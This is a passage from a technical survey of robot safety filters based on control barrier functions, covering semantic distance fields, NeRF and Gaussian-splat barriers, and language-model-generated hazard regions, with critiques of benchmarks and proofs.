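If a filter finds the nearest object before subtracting margins, h can be positive inside another object's margin and can jump as the robot moves. Suppose a box with no margin is 0.10 m to the robot's right, and a dog with a margin of 0.15 m is 0.12 m to its left. The filter selects the box and gets h = 0.10 m. If the robot moves 2 cm to the left, the dog becomes the nearest object and h drops to −0.05 m. Inflating each object by its margin first gives h = −0.03 m at the original position, because the robot is already inside the dog's margin. With this order, h still has kinks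 as the robot moves, but it doesn't jump.

Converting the truncated field back to occupied cells loses precision, because the field stores surface positions more finely than one cell. In their 2016 tests, Oleynikova and colleagues found clearly larger errors when they built the distance field from occupied cells than when they used the stored values. Inflation on a grid also works in whole cells, so on a 10 cm grid a 5 cm margin becomes either zero or 10 cm.

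The class of the nearest obstacle also sets the gain in α, so the robot can approach a ball faster than a dog. For a velocity-controlled robot, switching gains preserves the safety guarantee, because any positive gain keeps h from falling below zero. With acceleration control, the protected set itself depends on the gain. For example, a robot with h = 0.4 m and a closing speed of 0.3 m/s is inside the set if the first gain is 1 per second, but outside it if that gain is 0.5 per second. If the nearest object then changes from a box to a dog, the robot may leave the protected set even though its controller made no error. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone supplies suitable margins and gains in advance.

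### The benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on six scenes from ScanNet++, a dataset of detailed indoor 3D scans, with 486 pairs of start and goal positions. An acceleration-controlled robot attempted each pair with each of three filters: the semantic field, the same field without labels, and SAFER-Splat, Chen and colleagues' drone filter based on Gaussian splats. All three had the same amount of time to build their maps.

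They measured clearance against the ground-truth mesh rather than the robot's own map, so errors in the map count against the filter. They counted a collision when the clearance was negative after subtracting the robot's radius. Because a robot that stops early avoids the difficult part of the route, they compared clearance and collisions only up to the farthest point that every method reached on each route.

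| Method | Filter time per step | Progress to goal | Mean clearance | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER-Splat | 149 ms | 36.0% | 0.101 m | 21.6% |
| Distance field without labels | 2 ms | 69.7% | 0.106 m | 21.8% |
| Semantic distance field | 2 ms | 60.3% | 0.108 m | 20.0% |

The speed advantage over SAFER-Splat and the difference in progress are both large, but the difference in safety is small. Over 486 routes, collision rates of 21.8% and 20.0% correspond to about 106 and 97 collisions, so the labels prevented about nine, and the robot covered less of the route. Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and a difference of nine collisions is small enough that a different set of routes could plausibly change the ranking.

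With each of the three filters, the robot hit a real obstacle on about one route in five. The barrier condition would prevent nearly all of these collisions if the map were accurate and a feasible command existed at every step. Zhang and colleagues do not classify the collisions by cause, so it is unclear how many were due to the map and how many to the filter.

A second comparison covers only the two distance fields and splits the results by risk group. The margins were 0.15 m for high-risk objects, 0.05 m for mid-risk ones and zero for low-risk ones. For high-risk objects, the labels cut collisions from 14.6% to 11.6% but also cut progress from 66.9% to 53.4%. Mid-risk collisions fell from 24.8% to 22.4%, with a similar loss of progress. Low-risk results were identical, with 26.1% collisions.

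A margin of 15 cm increased the mean clearance from high-risk objects by only 0.6 cm. The scoring may partly explain this. If the semantic filter stops the robot farther from an object, the comparison ends there for both filters, so the plain filter's closer approach beyond that point doesn't count.

Zhang and colleagues assigned the benchmark's "risk" groups by the objects' geometric size, not by how dangerous they were, so a kitchen knife and a wooden spoon could end up in the same group. The results show that the filter can give different classes different amounts of room, but not whether the classes that got more room needed it. All filters also used the same gains, so the benchmark did not test the class-dependent gains.

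### The ball and the dog

In the hardware test, a person steered a small wheeled robot, an AgileX LIMO, with a joystick towards a basketball, which counted as low risk, and a dog, which counted as high risk. The barrier applied to a point a fixed distance ahead of the robot. Turning moves that point sideways, so the filter could steer as well as brake. The robot made 12 runs with each object:

| Obstacle | Distance at first intervention | Minimum clearance |
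|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.36 m | 0.14 m |
| Dog | 0.56 m | 0.41 m |

These are averages over the runs. The robot kept almost three times as far from the dog, a much clearer effect than in the benchmark. The test used one object of each kind and shows that the robot's behaviour follows from the label when the label is right. It doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the gain, because both were set more cautiously for the dog.

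In another test, the robot mapped a rectangular loop, drove it autonomously, and then drove it again after someone had put a basketball in the way. It added the ball to its map, went around it and finished the loop. The full system ran at 10 updates per second on a desktop graphics card, so the 2 ms filter step is a small part of the total delay. At 0.5 m/s, a robot moves 5 cm between updates.

### Deleting obstacles by label

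Some cells have to be deleted because a wheeled robot touches the floor and would always violate the safety constraint if floor cells counted as obstacles. But when the label alone determines which cells to delete, a labelling error can remove a real obstacle.

Confusing two classes on the obstacle list is much less dangerous than giving an obstacle a label that is not on the list. If the system takes a dog for a ball, the robot comes closer than it should, but the dog is still in the distance field. In the benchmark's settings, this error reduces the margin by at most 15 cm. If the label is not on the list, the field instead contains the distance to whatever is behind the obstacle. For example, suppose a box is 0.5 m ahead of the robot and a wall is 3 m ahead. While the box is in the field, with no margin around it, h is 0.5 m, and with α(h) = 0.5h the robot may approach at 0.25 m/s. Once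 the system drops the box, h is 3 m and the limit rises to 1.5 m/s. The filter then lets the robot drive into the box, and the barrier condition holds all the way to impact.

The system deletes the box when its label is wrong, even if it reconstructed the box accurately from many views. Voting over frames corrects occasional labeling errors, but not errors the network makes consistently. Consistent errors are more likely because the fixed class list has no "none of these" option. Deletion can also affect only part of an object. If the network labels the base of an office chair as floor, the map keeps the seat but loses the base, which a low robot would hit.

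The benchmark gives little information about how often this happens. Low-risk objects had no margin, so the labels could have changed those results only by deleting cells or by changing the route near other objects. The results were identical, which suggests that either the deletions did not affect those routes or both fields had the same cells removed.

A safer design would use geometry to identify obstacles, for example by treating every occupied cell above the estimated floor plane as one, and use labels only to add margin. A wrong label could then shrink the clearance to the default but could not remove the object. The robot would also have to avoid things it could safely push through, such as a hanging curtain. An object shorter than the error in the floor estimate would still be missed.

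## Safe sets from neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats

A distance field needs a map that separates solid from free space, which neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats do not directly provide. Computer vision researchers developed both to reproduce photographs, training each model until its rendered images match the camera's. Roboticists like these models because they capture fine detail and need only ordinary images taken from known positions. A safety filter that uses one must first convert it into a distance or a substitute for one.

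### A scene without surfaces

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density ρ. The density is the chance, per metre of travel, that a light ray stops at that point. To predict one pixel, the software follows the pixel's ray away from the camera and averages the colours along it. The colour at depth t gets the weight

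ρ(t) · exp(−∫₀ᵗ ρ(s) ds)

where the exponential is the chance that the ray gets as far as t. Averaging the depths with the same weights gives a rendered depth for the pixel.

Ideally, the density would be zero in air and very high inside objects, so that every ray stopped at a surface. In a trained NeRF, the density rises gradually. If it is 20 per metre from some depth onward, rays travel 5 cm past that depth on average, and 14% of them travel more than 10 cm. Because the density does not mark exactly where a surface begins, anyone who wants a surface has to choose a cutoff density.

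### Checking the next view before moving

Tong, Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions*, built what appears to be the first barrier function on a NeRF. They avoided the cutoff by using rendered depth. Their h, with the sign flipped to match the convention used here, is the smallest depth in the camera image minus a margin of 0.1 m. Each control step works as follows:

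1. A new colour-and-depth image updates the NeRF and the estimate of the robot's pose.
2. A simple motion model predicts the pose that the nominal command would lead to.
3. The NeRF renders the depth image the camera would see from there, which gives the next value of h.
4. The filter accepts the command if the next h is at least half the current one. Otherwise it draws random commands near the nominal one and looks for one that passes.

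The test in step 4 is the barrier condition for discrete steps. It lets the clearance beyond the margin, h, shrink by at most half at each step, so h never reaches zero. At 1 m/s and ten commands a second, a robot moves 10 cm per step. Once it is less than 0.3 m from a wall, h is below 0.2 m and another 10 cm would more than halve it, so the filter has to slow the robot. In the simulation, the filter first intervened at about 0.25 m from the wall.

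That simulation was small, with five runs per setting in one room. The robot started 2.5 m from a wall with a command to drive straight at it, and the filter brought the robot to a smooth stop. Rendering was the bottleneck, since checking ten candidate commands took 0.095 s, nearly all the time between commands. The candidates are random, so all ten may fail the check.

Tong and colleagues also tried a barrier built directly from the density at the robot's position. With cutoffs of 30 and 40, the filter did not intervene and the robot drove into the wall. With a cutoff of 20, the filter found no acceptable command. The density near the walls was not particularly high. Rendered depth worked better, but it covers only what the predicted image shows, so a robot could still back into something behind it. The paper leaves blind spots and reconstruction errors to future work.

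### Density as a collision probability

Chen, Culbertson and Schwager (2023), in *CATNIPS*, kept the density and gave it a probabilistic meaning. They proved, under smoothness assumptions, that a NeRF renders the same expected colours as a random scatter of tiny particles, with more particles where the density is higher. Integrating the density over the robot's body then gives Λ, the expected number of particles inside the body. The chance of finding at most N particles there is

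e^(−Λ) · (1 + Λ + Λ²/2! + … + Λ^N/N!)

The designer chooses N based on how much overlap seems tolerable, such as 3% of the robot's volume, and sets a minimum probability, such as 95%. With N = 3, a position with Λ = 1 has a probability of 98% and passes, while one with Λ = 2 has a probability of 86% and fails.

CATNIPS is a route planner rather than a filter. It sorts a voxel grid (a grid of small cubes) into permitted and forbidden positions about once a second, and plans smooth curves through the permitted ones about three times a second. It was tested on 100 routes in each of three scenes, a simulated Stonehenge and two real places. In every setting, the share of route points that met the overlap limit exceeded the required probability. A drone also flew 12 routes in one of the real scenes without a collision. A density cutoff that gave reasonable results in Stonehenge was unsafe in the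 real scenes, so the probability threshold carried over better between scenes.

The 95% applies to each point on a route separately. If 20 points each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the whole route would be clear only 36% of the time. Real failures cluster, and roughly the required share of whole routes also passed in the tests, but the method does not guarantee this.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and Schwager later used Gaussian splats in SAFER-Splat, the drone filter from the last section's benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that SAFER-Splat was 20 to 50 times faster than the 2022 barrier, retrained on a newer NeRF. The NeRF barrier also had major violations and failed completely in one scene.

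### From Gaussians to distances

A Gaussian splat represents a scene with many small Gaussian blobs, often hundreds of thousands. Each has a centre μ, an opacity, a colour, and a covariance matrix Σ that sets its size, shape and orientation. Software usually starts from a sparse point cloud and adjusts these values until the rendered images match photographs of the scene.

A Gaussian also fades out without an edge, but it is easy to give it one. The filter treats the ellipsoid within a chosen number of standard deviations of the centre as solid. Chen and colleagues describe the ellipsoid that contains 99% of each Gaussian as the scene's minimal geometry, yet their filter uses the 1σ ellipsoid, whose semi-axes are the standard deviations. The 99% ellipsoid is 3.4 times as long in every direction. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the solid region extends 3 cm from the centre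 with the 1σ ellipsoid and 10 cm with the 99% ellipsoid. The barrier does not use opacity, so a faint Gaussian counts as much as an opaque one.

The filter then needs the distance from the robot's centre p to each ellipsoid. It first shifts and rotates the coordinates so that the ellipsoid is centred at the origin and aligned with the axes, with semi-axes s₁, s₂ and s₃. The nearest point y on the ellipsoid has coordinates

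yᵢ = sᵢ² pᵢ / (λ + sᵢ²)

where λ is the one unknown number that puts y exactly on the surface:

Σᵢ sᵢ² pᵢ² / (λ + sᵢ²)² = 1

The left side falls steadily as λ grows, so the software can solve for λ by bisection. It tests the midpoint of an interval, keeps the half that must contain the solution, and repeats. Twenty rounds shrink the interval by a factor of about a million, and a graphics card can do this for all Gaussians at once.

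For an ellipsoid with semi-axes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 m and a robot at (0.3, 0.2, 0), the left side is 1.18 at λ = 0.025, which is too large, and 0.56 at λ = 0.05, which is too small. Bisection gives λ ≈ 0.0296. The nearest point is then (0.173, 0.051, 0), and the distance is 0.196 m.

The barrier h for one Gaussian is the squared distance minus (r + ε)², where r is the robot's radius and ε is a safety buffer. The squared distance counts as negative inside the ellipsoid. In the example, r + ε = 0.15 m gives h = 0.016 m². Squaring the distance keeps the derivatives simple. The gradient is 2(p − y), which points away from the nearest point. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the robot moves and can also be computed from λ without another search.

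### One constraint per Gaussian

SAFER-Splat treats the drone as a robot that takes acceleration commands, so it uses the second-order condition from the first section, with gains α and β:

∇h·u + vᵀHv + (α + β)ḣ + αβh ≥ 0

Each Gaussian contributes one such constraint. The command u₀ = −(α + β)v, which brakes in proportion to the velocity, satisfies all of them at once as long as the robot is outside every ellipsoid by the required distance, so the constraints do not conflict there. Under this command, the ∇h·u term cancels (α + β)ḣ. The remaining terms, vᵀHv and αβh, are both nonnegative, the first because an ellipsoid is convex. Chen and colleagues also show that u₀ stays within an acceleration limit a_max if the top speed is v_max and α + β is at most a_max/v_max. A drone limited to 1 m/s and 5 m/s² can therefore use gains that sum to at most 5 per second.

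The braking command u₀ also makes the program much smaller. Each constraint limits acceleration to one side of a plane, and most are redundant because other constraints already rule out the same accelerations. Finding the redundant ones normally starts with a computationally intensive search for a point that satisfies every constraint, but u₀ already does. Pruning removes about 99.9% of the constraints, leaving roughly 300 out of 300,000 for the solver, without changing the result. If the robot already overlaps an ellipsoid, u₀ may violate that ellipsoid's constraint, so the filter always keeps it.

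### Simulations and flights

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories in each of five maps, which ranged from 15,000 to 500,000 Gaussians. They also tested two simpler versions of their filter, one that replaced each ellipsoid with a bounding sphere and one that used only the centres. In the detailed maps, the centres-only version did about as well as the ellipsoids, and the spheres were slightly more conservative. The exact shape should matter more in coarse maps with long, thin Gaussians, and the map with the fewest Gaussians began to show this difference. All versions occasionally violated the constraint, which Chen and colleagues attributed to noise in the dynamics.

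SAFER-Splat scored the trajectories by their distance to the high-resolution splat, on the grounds that it looked better than the reconstruction from standard photogrammetry software. *Splat-Nav* (2024), a route planner by several of the same people, gives the same reason and adds that many of its scenes come from the real world and have no ground-truth mesh. The filter and the scoring therefore used the same geometry, except perhaps in the coarse map. Such a test can show that the filter enforces its own constraint, but it cannot detect a collision with a chair that is missing from the splat. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which was scored against a mesh, SAFER-Splat collided on about a fifth of the routes.

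The hardware tests used real obstacles. A drone 22 cm across sent images, depth points and pose estimates over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which trained the splat and ran the filter at 15 updates per second. The team built the maps entirely in flight, and each held 150,000 to 300,000 Gaussians. After 5 to 30 seconds of mapping, the team switched on the filter, and an operator repeatedly tried to fly the drone into obstacles in three setups.

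The operator never managed to cause a collision. In two of the setups, h briefly fell below zero, by the equivalent of 1 to 4 mm. Chen and colleagues blame the drone's low-level controller, which tracked the filtered commands imperfectly, probably because of airflow near the obstacles. These violations are measured in the map, and a buffer of a centimetre or two would absorb them. The flights are good evidence that the whole system works on static, well-observed obstacles at modest speed, but three setups are too few to show how often the map is wrong.

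### A missing condition in the theorem

Chen and colleagues state in their theorem that the quadratic program always has a solution if the robot's position is in the safe set, and they conclude that the safe set is forward invariant. The first claim is right, because u₀ is a solution, but the conclusion does not follow, because the theorem places no condition on speed.

As the first section explained, a second-order filter protects only a robot that also starts with ḣ + αh ≥ 0, a condition that *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) includes in its invariance lemma. Suppose α = β = 1 per second, and the robot starts with h = 0.1 and ḣ = −1. The position is permitted, but ḣ + αh is −0.9. If the filter lets the constraint hold with equality, then ḧ + 2ḣ + h = 0, and the solution is

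h(t) = (0.1 − 0.9t) e^(−t)

This crosses zero after about 0.11 s and keeps falling for another second, although the constraint holds at every instant.

For a drone with r + ε = 0.15 m, these numbers put its centre 0.35 m from an ellipsoid, flying straight towards it at 1.43 m/s. The drone has 0.2 m of clearance left, but the command u₀ would take 0.71 m to stop it, so it would hit the obstacle while obeying the constraint. The constraint would even let a pilot accelerate towards the obstacle at 3.1 m/s² at that moment, because the term vᵀHv is large when the drone closes fast.

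Adding ḣ + αh ≥ 0 to the assumptions makes the theorem correct. A drone that starts at rest satisfies this condition automatically, and the filter then maintains it. But the condition restricts a drone that is already moving. With α = 1, the drone in the example could approach at no more than 0.14 m/s.

Higher gains relax the restriction. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) proves that suitable gains exist for any closed and bounded set of starting states strictly inside the safe set. In the example, α must be at least 10 per second. But α + β cannot exceed a_max/v_max, so a drone with a top speed of 1.43 m/s would need to accelerate at more than 14 m/s², well above gravity.

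The gap probably did little harm in the flights because they were slow. It could still matter, because the team switched the filter on mid-flight, when the drone might already have been moving. The same condition also has to hold again whenever a new Gaussian appears in front of a moving drone.

### Covering the splat with polytopes

A large Gaussian splat does not fit in a small drone's memory. The scenes in *PolyMerge* (Hong, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) contain 1.1 to 1.6 million Gaussians and take up 474 to 719 MB, while a palm-sized Crazyflie has memory in the kilobyte range. The method marks every voxel that touches a 1σ ellipsoid as occupied and wraps groups of neighbouring voxels in convex polytopes (solids with flat faces). It then repeatedly merges the pair of polytopes whose merger adds the least empty space, until there are few enough for the hardware.

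Every step only enlarges the obstacles, so the polytopes provably contain every ellipsoid. Simulated navigation ran about 100 times faster than with SAFER-Splat. Using fewer polytopes blocks more free space. With 150 polytopes the real drone flew through hoops, but with 10 the polytopes covered the hoop openings and it had to go around. In ten flights at each of five polytope counts, the drone reached the goal without getting stuck 70 to 100% of the time.

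Hong and colleagues define the splat as the ground truth, so their proof compares the polytopes with the splat, not with the room. Two steps between the proof and the drone also weaken the guarantee. First, the barrier uses a smooth approximation of the distance to each polytope, which overestimates the clearance where several faces meet. With their smoothing constant and three faces at a corner, the error is about 1.1 cm if the map is in metres. Second, and more importantly, they deleted every voxel that touched fewer than 30 ellipsoids before building the polytopes for the real drone. This removes floaters, which are stray Gaussians in empty air that would otherwise become phantom obstacles. It could also remove a thin cable or a pole that few images show, because these too could have fewer than 30 ellipsoids.

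### One barrier from tail risk

Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *Splat-CBF*, keep all the Gaussians but combine them into a single constraint. They treat the distance from the robot to each Gaussian as uncertain. It follows a normal distribution whose mean is the distance to the centre and whose standard deviation σ is the Gaussian's largest semi-axis. The clearance ρ is the average of the worst fraction ε of possible distances, minus the robot's radius. Statisticians call such an average the average value-at-risk, or tail risk. For a normal distribution it has a simple form:

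ρ = distance to centre − kσ − robot radius

Here k is 1.16 for ε = 0.30 and 1.75 for ε = 0.10. The derivation is probabilistic, but the result is a sphere around each Gaussian with a radius of k times its longest semi-axis. This is more cautious than SAFER-Splat's ellipsoid, sometimes much more. For a flat patch of wall with semi-axes of 10, 10 and 1 cm, the ellipsoid extends 1 cm from the centre, perpendicular to the wall, while the sphere extends 11.6 cm with ε = 0.30 and 17.5 cm with ε = 0.10.

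Spheres may also describe obstacles less accurately. *CollisionSplatting* (2026) compared several distance tests as collision detectors in the Stonehenge scene. The tests from Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat did about as well as its own, but a test that assumes spherical Gaussians did worse.

The final barrier is a smooth minimum over all Gaussians:

h = −(1/β) ln Σᵢ e^(−βρᵢ)

Here β is a smoothing constant set to 300, not SAFER-Splat's gain. This h never exceeds the true minimum and falls below it by at most ln(M)/β, where M is the number of Gaussians. For a map of 526,000 Gaussians, that bound is 0.044. The error is on the safe side, unlike that of the point-cloud barrier of Dai and colleagues, which uses an average instead of a sum.

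With one smooth function the filter needs only one constraint, but the braking command that satisfied every constraint in SAFER-Splat is no longer guaranteed to satisfy it. Halfway between two obstacles the two gradients cancel, so the commanded acceleration drops out of the constraint. The smooth minimum also curves sharply there. If a robot crosses the midline at 0.5 m/s towards one of the obstacles, the curvature term is −300 × 0.5² = −75 m/s². With h = 0.5 m and gains of 1 per second, the remaining terms add only 0.5 m/s², so no command satisfies the constraint. This happens in a band about a centimetre wide, which a robot can pass through between two updates. The invariance claim in *Splat-CBF* assumes that a feasible command exists at every update.

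Khass and colleagues compared the three filters on an acceleration-controlled robot in four scenes, with 100 trials per scene. A trial succeeded if the robot's final distance from the goal was at most 10% of its starting distance.

| Method | Safety | Success | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER-Splat | 99.5% | 88.5% | 63.82 ms |
| PolyMerge | 96.8% | 95.5% | 1.16 ms |
| Splat-CBF, ε = 0.30 | 99.5% | 93.3% | 0.99 ms |
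| Splat-CBF, ε = 0.10 | 99.5% | 83.5% | 1.00 ms |

Splat-CBF's main result is that it runs about 64 times as fast as SAFER-Splat. PolyMerge is about as fast as Splat-CBF once it has its polytopes, which took between half a minute and a minute and a half to prepare. Splat-CBF and SAFER-Splat each failed two of 400 trials, while PolyMerge failed 13. Some of PolyMerge's extra failures may come from the set-up, since Hong and colleagues built its barrier for a robot that follows velocity commands.

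"Safety" here is the share of trials in which the clearance never became negative, as measured by the same collision checker for all methods. The scenes are Gaussian maps, and most come from real places without a ground-truth mesh, so the checker almost certainly measured distance to the splat. If so, the 99.5% describes how well the filter avoids collisions with the mapped scene. Khass and colleagues similarly guarantee that the robot stays safe "with respect to the learned scene representation".

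The more cautious setting kept the robot farther from the Gaussians but did not make it safer by this measure, and in one scene it cut success from 85% to 64%. Enlarging every obstacle closes narrow passages. *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields* (Khass, Cosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an earlier version of the barrier. Its more cautious setting was safe in 98% of trials in two of the four scenes, while SAFER-Splat was safe in at least 99% in every scene. The suggested cause is that larger obstacles leave the robot too few permitted motions when it starts close to an obstacle.

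The barrier has also run on a real car-like robot, which drove 28.2 m while mapping an indoor space. A second, soft barrier steered the camera towards poorly seen areas. The smallest h was 0.046 m, again measured in the robot's own map. The map stays fixed during each control interval, so the invariance argument covers one interval at a time.

### Fast drones

These barriers all assume that the robot carries out the filtered command immediately, but a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026) shows that the true rate of change of h differs from the rate expected under the commanded acceleration by ∇ᵥh·e, where ∇ᵥh is the gradient of h with respect to velocity and e is the difference between the real and the commanded acceleration. In its simulations, e was small below 1 m/s and grew rapidly with speed.

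Their barrier depends on direction as well as distance. It is non-negative when a straight line along the current velocity misses the ellipsoid, so the drone starts to turn early instead of braking late. The filter considers only Gaussians within a chosen radius, because every straight line in an enclosed room eventually hits a wall. That radius determines how early the filter reacts. The filter enforces the barrier through the full rotor dynamics. In simulation, it reduced average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by 47% compared with SAFER-Splat and ran 2.25 times faster. SAFER-Splat levelled off near 3.5 m/s, while the new filter followed commands up to 4.5 m/s. The drone hit none of the map's obstacles with either filter.

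*Perception-Integrated Safety Critical Control via Analytic Collision Cone Barrier Functions* (2025) presents an earlier version without the rotor dynamics. This version did worse than SAFER-Splat when the robot started very close to an obstacle, because the robot could not turn away in time.

For flights on real hardware, Tscholl and colleagues added a backup barrier. At each update it simulates braking to a hover, and uses that manoeuvre if the quadratic program has no solution. In four flights with 87,356 Gaussians in the map, the drone stayed at least 0.167 m from obstacles. On 2.8% of updates it was outside the set for which the proof holds, mostly because commands arrived about 80 ms late and the motors lagged. An extra margin around the Gaussians compensated for these deviations. This filter has the most realistic dynamics of the group, but its proof still covers only the model, and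 the evidence for the physical drone is limited to test flights. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, which removed another source of error.

### Objects with no ellipsoids

Splat-CBF's tail risk adds a margin for uncertainty, but this margin may not reflect errors in the map because it depends on the covariance Σ, which comes from fitting colours. Tscholl and colleagues point out that Σ describes the shape of a splat rather than measurement error. A large Gaussian with σ = 10 cm may cover a plain patch of wall whose position the robot has measured well, yet it gets a margin of 11.6 cm at ε = 0.30. A thin cable made of Gaussians with σ = 3 mm gets a margin of only 3.5 mm, even if a pose error has put it 5 cm from its true place.

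An object with no Gaussians gets no margin. Suppose a clean glass door stands 0.5 m in front of the robot and the wall behind it is 3.5 m from the robot. The cameras see the wall through the glass, and Gaussians on the wall are enough to reproduce every photograph. The smooth minimum is a sum over Gaussians, so the door contributes nothing to it. If the wall's Gaussians have σ = 5 cm, the computed clearance before subtracting the robot's radius is 3.44 m at ε = 0.30 and 3.41 m at ε = 0.10. Even at ε = 0.001 it is 3.33 m, because lowering ε adds margin only around the wall.

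The same is true of the other methods. SAFER-Splat's buffer ε, which is a length and unrelated to the tail fraction, enlarges only the ellipsoids that exist. PolyMerge covers those same ellipsoids, and CATNIPS assigns a collision probability of zero wherever the density is zero. Chen and colleagues state that SAFER-Splat assumes a fairly accurate map and moving objects break this assumption. If a person steps into a mapped corridor, the filter treats the space they occupy as free until the cameras have seen them and training has added ellipsoids for them.

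## Safe sets shaped by what an object is

The barriers described so far treat a place as unsafe because something solid is there or close by. The class-dependent margins of Zhang and colleagues enlarge the unsafe set around an obstacle, but the set keeps the object's shape. Some hazards are shaped differently from the object that causes them. A robot arm can carry a dry sponge through the empty space above a laptop, but a full cup there could spill onto the keyboard. To keep the cup out, the software has to turn the label "laptop" into a region of empty space and then into a barrier function.

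### A pillar above a laptop

For each labelled object in their map, Brunke and colleagues ask GPT-4o, a large language model, whether it would be dangerous to hold the object in the gripper in a given position relative to the mapped one. They use 12 relations, including above, under and around. Each prompt covers one mapped object and one relation, and the software asks several times and takes the majority answer. Their cluttered test scene of 17 objects needs 204 questions before repeats. For a cup of water near a laptop, the pair judged dangerous is (laptop, above).

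The software then builds the region in three steps:

1. It copies the laptop's point cloud and moves the copy up, beyond the arm's reach.
2. It fits one superquadric to both copies. Superquadrics are a family of smooth shapes that range from ellipsoids to rounded boxes.
3. It uses the formula of the fitted shape as the barrier function.

With p = (x, y, z) as the position of the end effector (the arm's hand) in the superquadric's own axes, the barrier is

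h(p) = (|x/a_x|^(2/ε₂) + |y/a_y|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/a_z|^(2/ε₁) − 1

Here a_x, a_y and a_z are the semi-axes, and ε₁ and ε₂ control how square the shape is. The function is zero on the surface and negative inside. If both ε values are 1, the shape is an ellipsoid, which would bulge in the middle of the pillar and block space beside the laptop. Smaller values give nearly vertical walls.

For a laptop 34 cm wide and 24 cm deep under a pillar 1.2 m tall, with both ε values at 0.2, h is about 12 when a cup 20 cm above the table is 5 cm from the side of the pillar. At 2 cm, h is about 2, and above the middle of the laptop it is −0.98. Because h is not a distance, the choice of α matters more than it does for a distance field. With α(h) = h², which Brunke and colleagues used in one test, the cup may approach at up to 0.25 m/s from 5 cm away and up to 0.03 m/s from 2 cm away.

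The filter chooses joint velocities u, so the barrier condition is ∇h·J(q)u ≥ −α(h), where the matrix J(q) converts joint velocities into end-effector velocity. Each superquadric adds one such constraint. An open laptop is L-shaped from the side, so Brunke and colleagues fit separate superquadrics to its keyboard and screen.

The barrier checks only one point, the end effector's position. If the gripper holds an 8 cm wide cup at its centre, the cup can hang 4 cm over the laptop when h reaches zero, unless someone enlarges the pillar.

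### Tests on a real arm

Brunke and colleagues first tested the language model on more than 50 constraints they had written, covering every rule type in their system. GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it returned were correct. When a single prompt asked for everything at once, it found 78%, and only 29% of what it returned was correct. At 60%, a list of 50 true constraints would come with about 33 unnecessary ones. An unnecessary pillar blocks a lot of space because the arm cannot pass over it. The team adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on this test set, so the model probably misses more on new objects.

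In the hardware test, an operator steered a Franka arm in three scenes while it held various objects or nothing. The test covered eight combinations of scene and held object, with five trajectories each. The table gives the average share of time steps that violated at least one constraint.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision-only filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% |
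| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36.3% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% |

With the semantic filter, the share was zero in all 40 trajectories. This is a good result for the control half of the system, but the test only counts violations of constraints the system itself generated. If the language model had failed to mark the space above the laptop as dangerous, a cup passing through it would not have counted as a violation. The task was also fairly easy for a barrier filter, since the scenes were static and the arm followed velocity commands.

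The filter also worked with learned policies. In a real kitchen, Brunke and colleagues trained policies for five transport tasks and ran each five times. The filter stopped unsafe actions such as putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small user study, people moving a bottle by remote control completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it. They never violated constraints with the filter, but did so 5% of the time without it.

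### Shelves, and shapes without a fit

A pillar that reaches the top of the workspace doesn't account for objects between the cup and the laptop. If a shelf covers the laptop, a spill would land on the shelf, but the filter still blocks the space above the shelf. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) takes the shelf into account. A language model gives each pair of objects six danger weights, one for each direction (up, down and four sideways), and a distance over which the danger fades. The software measures distance along the shortest path through free space and reduces the weight further when this path is longer than the straight line.

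In one test, a table stood over the laptop, so the path to the laptop from a point 23 cm above it grew to 39.5 cm. The risk at that point fell to about three millionths of its unshielded value. Such a steep drop can be a problem because the formula amplifies weights close to 1 so strongly that a detour only 3% longer than the straight line removes more than 99% of the penalty. The head of a desk lamp, 8 cm across and halfway between the cup and the laptop, is enough to cause such a detour but would not catch much of a spill.

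The route planner also treats the risk as a cost to weigh against other costs, not as a constraint. In the laptop scene, planning only reduced the highest risk along the route from 0.999 to 0.691, so the cup still entered the dangerous region.

Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, keep the pillar but do not fit a superquadric. They stretch the laptop's points upward to a fixed height, count the points in each voxel and blur the counts into a smooth density ρ. The filter then uses

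Γ = 1 + ln(ρ_ref/ρ)/κ

where ρ_ref is the density at the surface and κ sets how far the field reaches. Γ − 1 has the same sign as a barrier function, but the filter bends the arm's velocity around the region instead of solving a quadratic program. The region can have any shape the points have, including an L. The software also evaluates Γ at the corners, face centres and centre of a box around the held object and uses the lowest value, which addresses the overhanging cup.

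In simulation, the arm moved a cup next to a laptop in ten random layouts, three times each. It reached the goal without entering the region in 60% of runs, compared with 10% for plain obstacle avoidance. On a real arm, the method succeeded in all five runs, compared with one for plain avoidance. The simulated cup still spent an average of 2.5% of its path inside the region, so the method does not keep the cup out as strictly as a barrier should.

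### From a camera image to predicates

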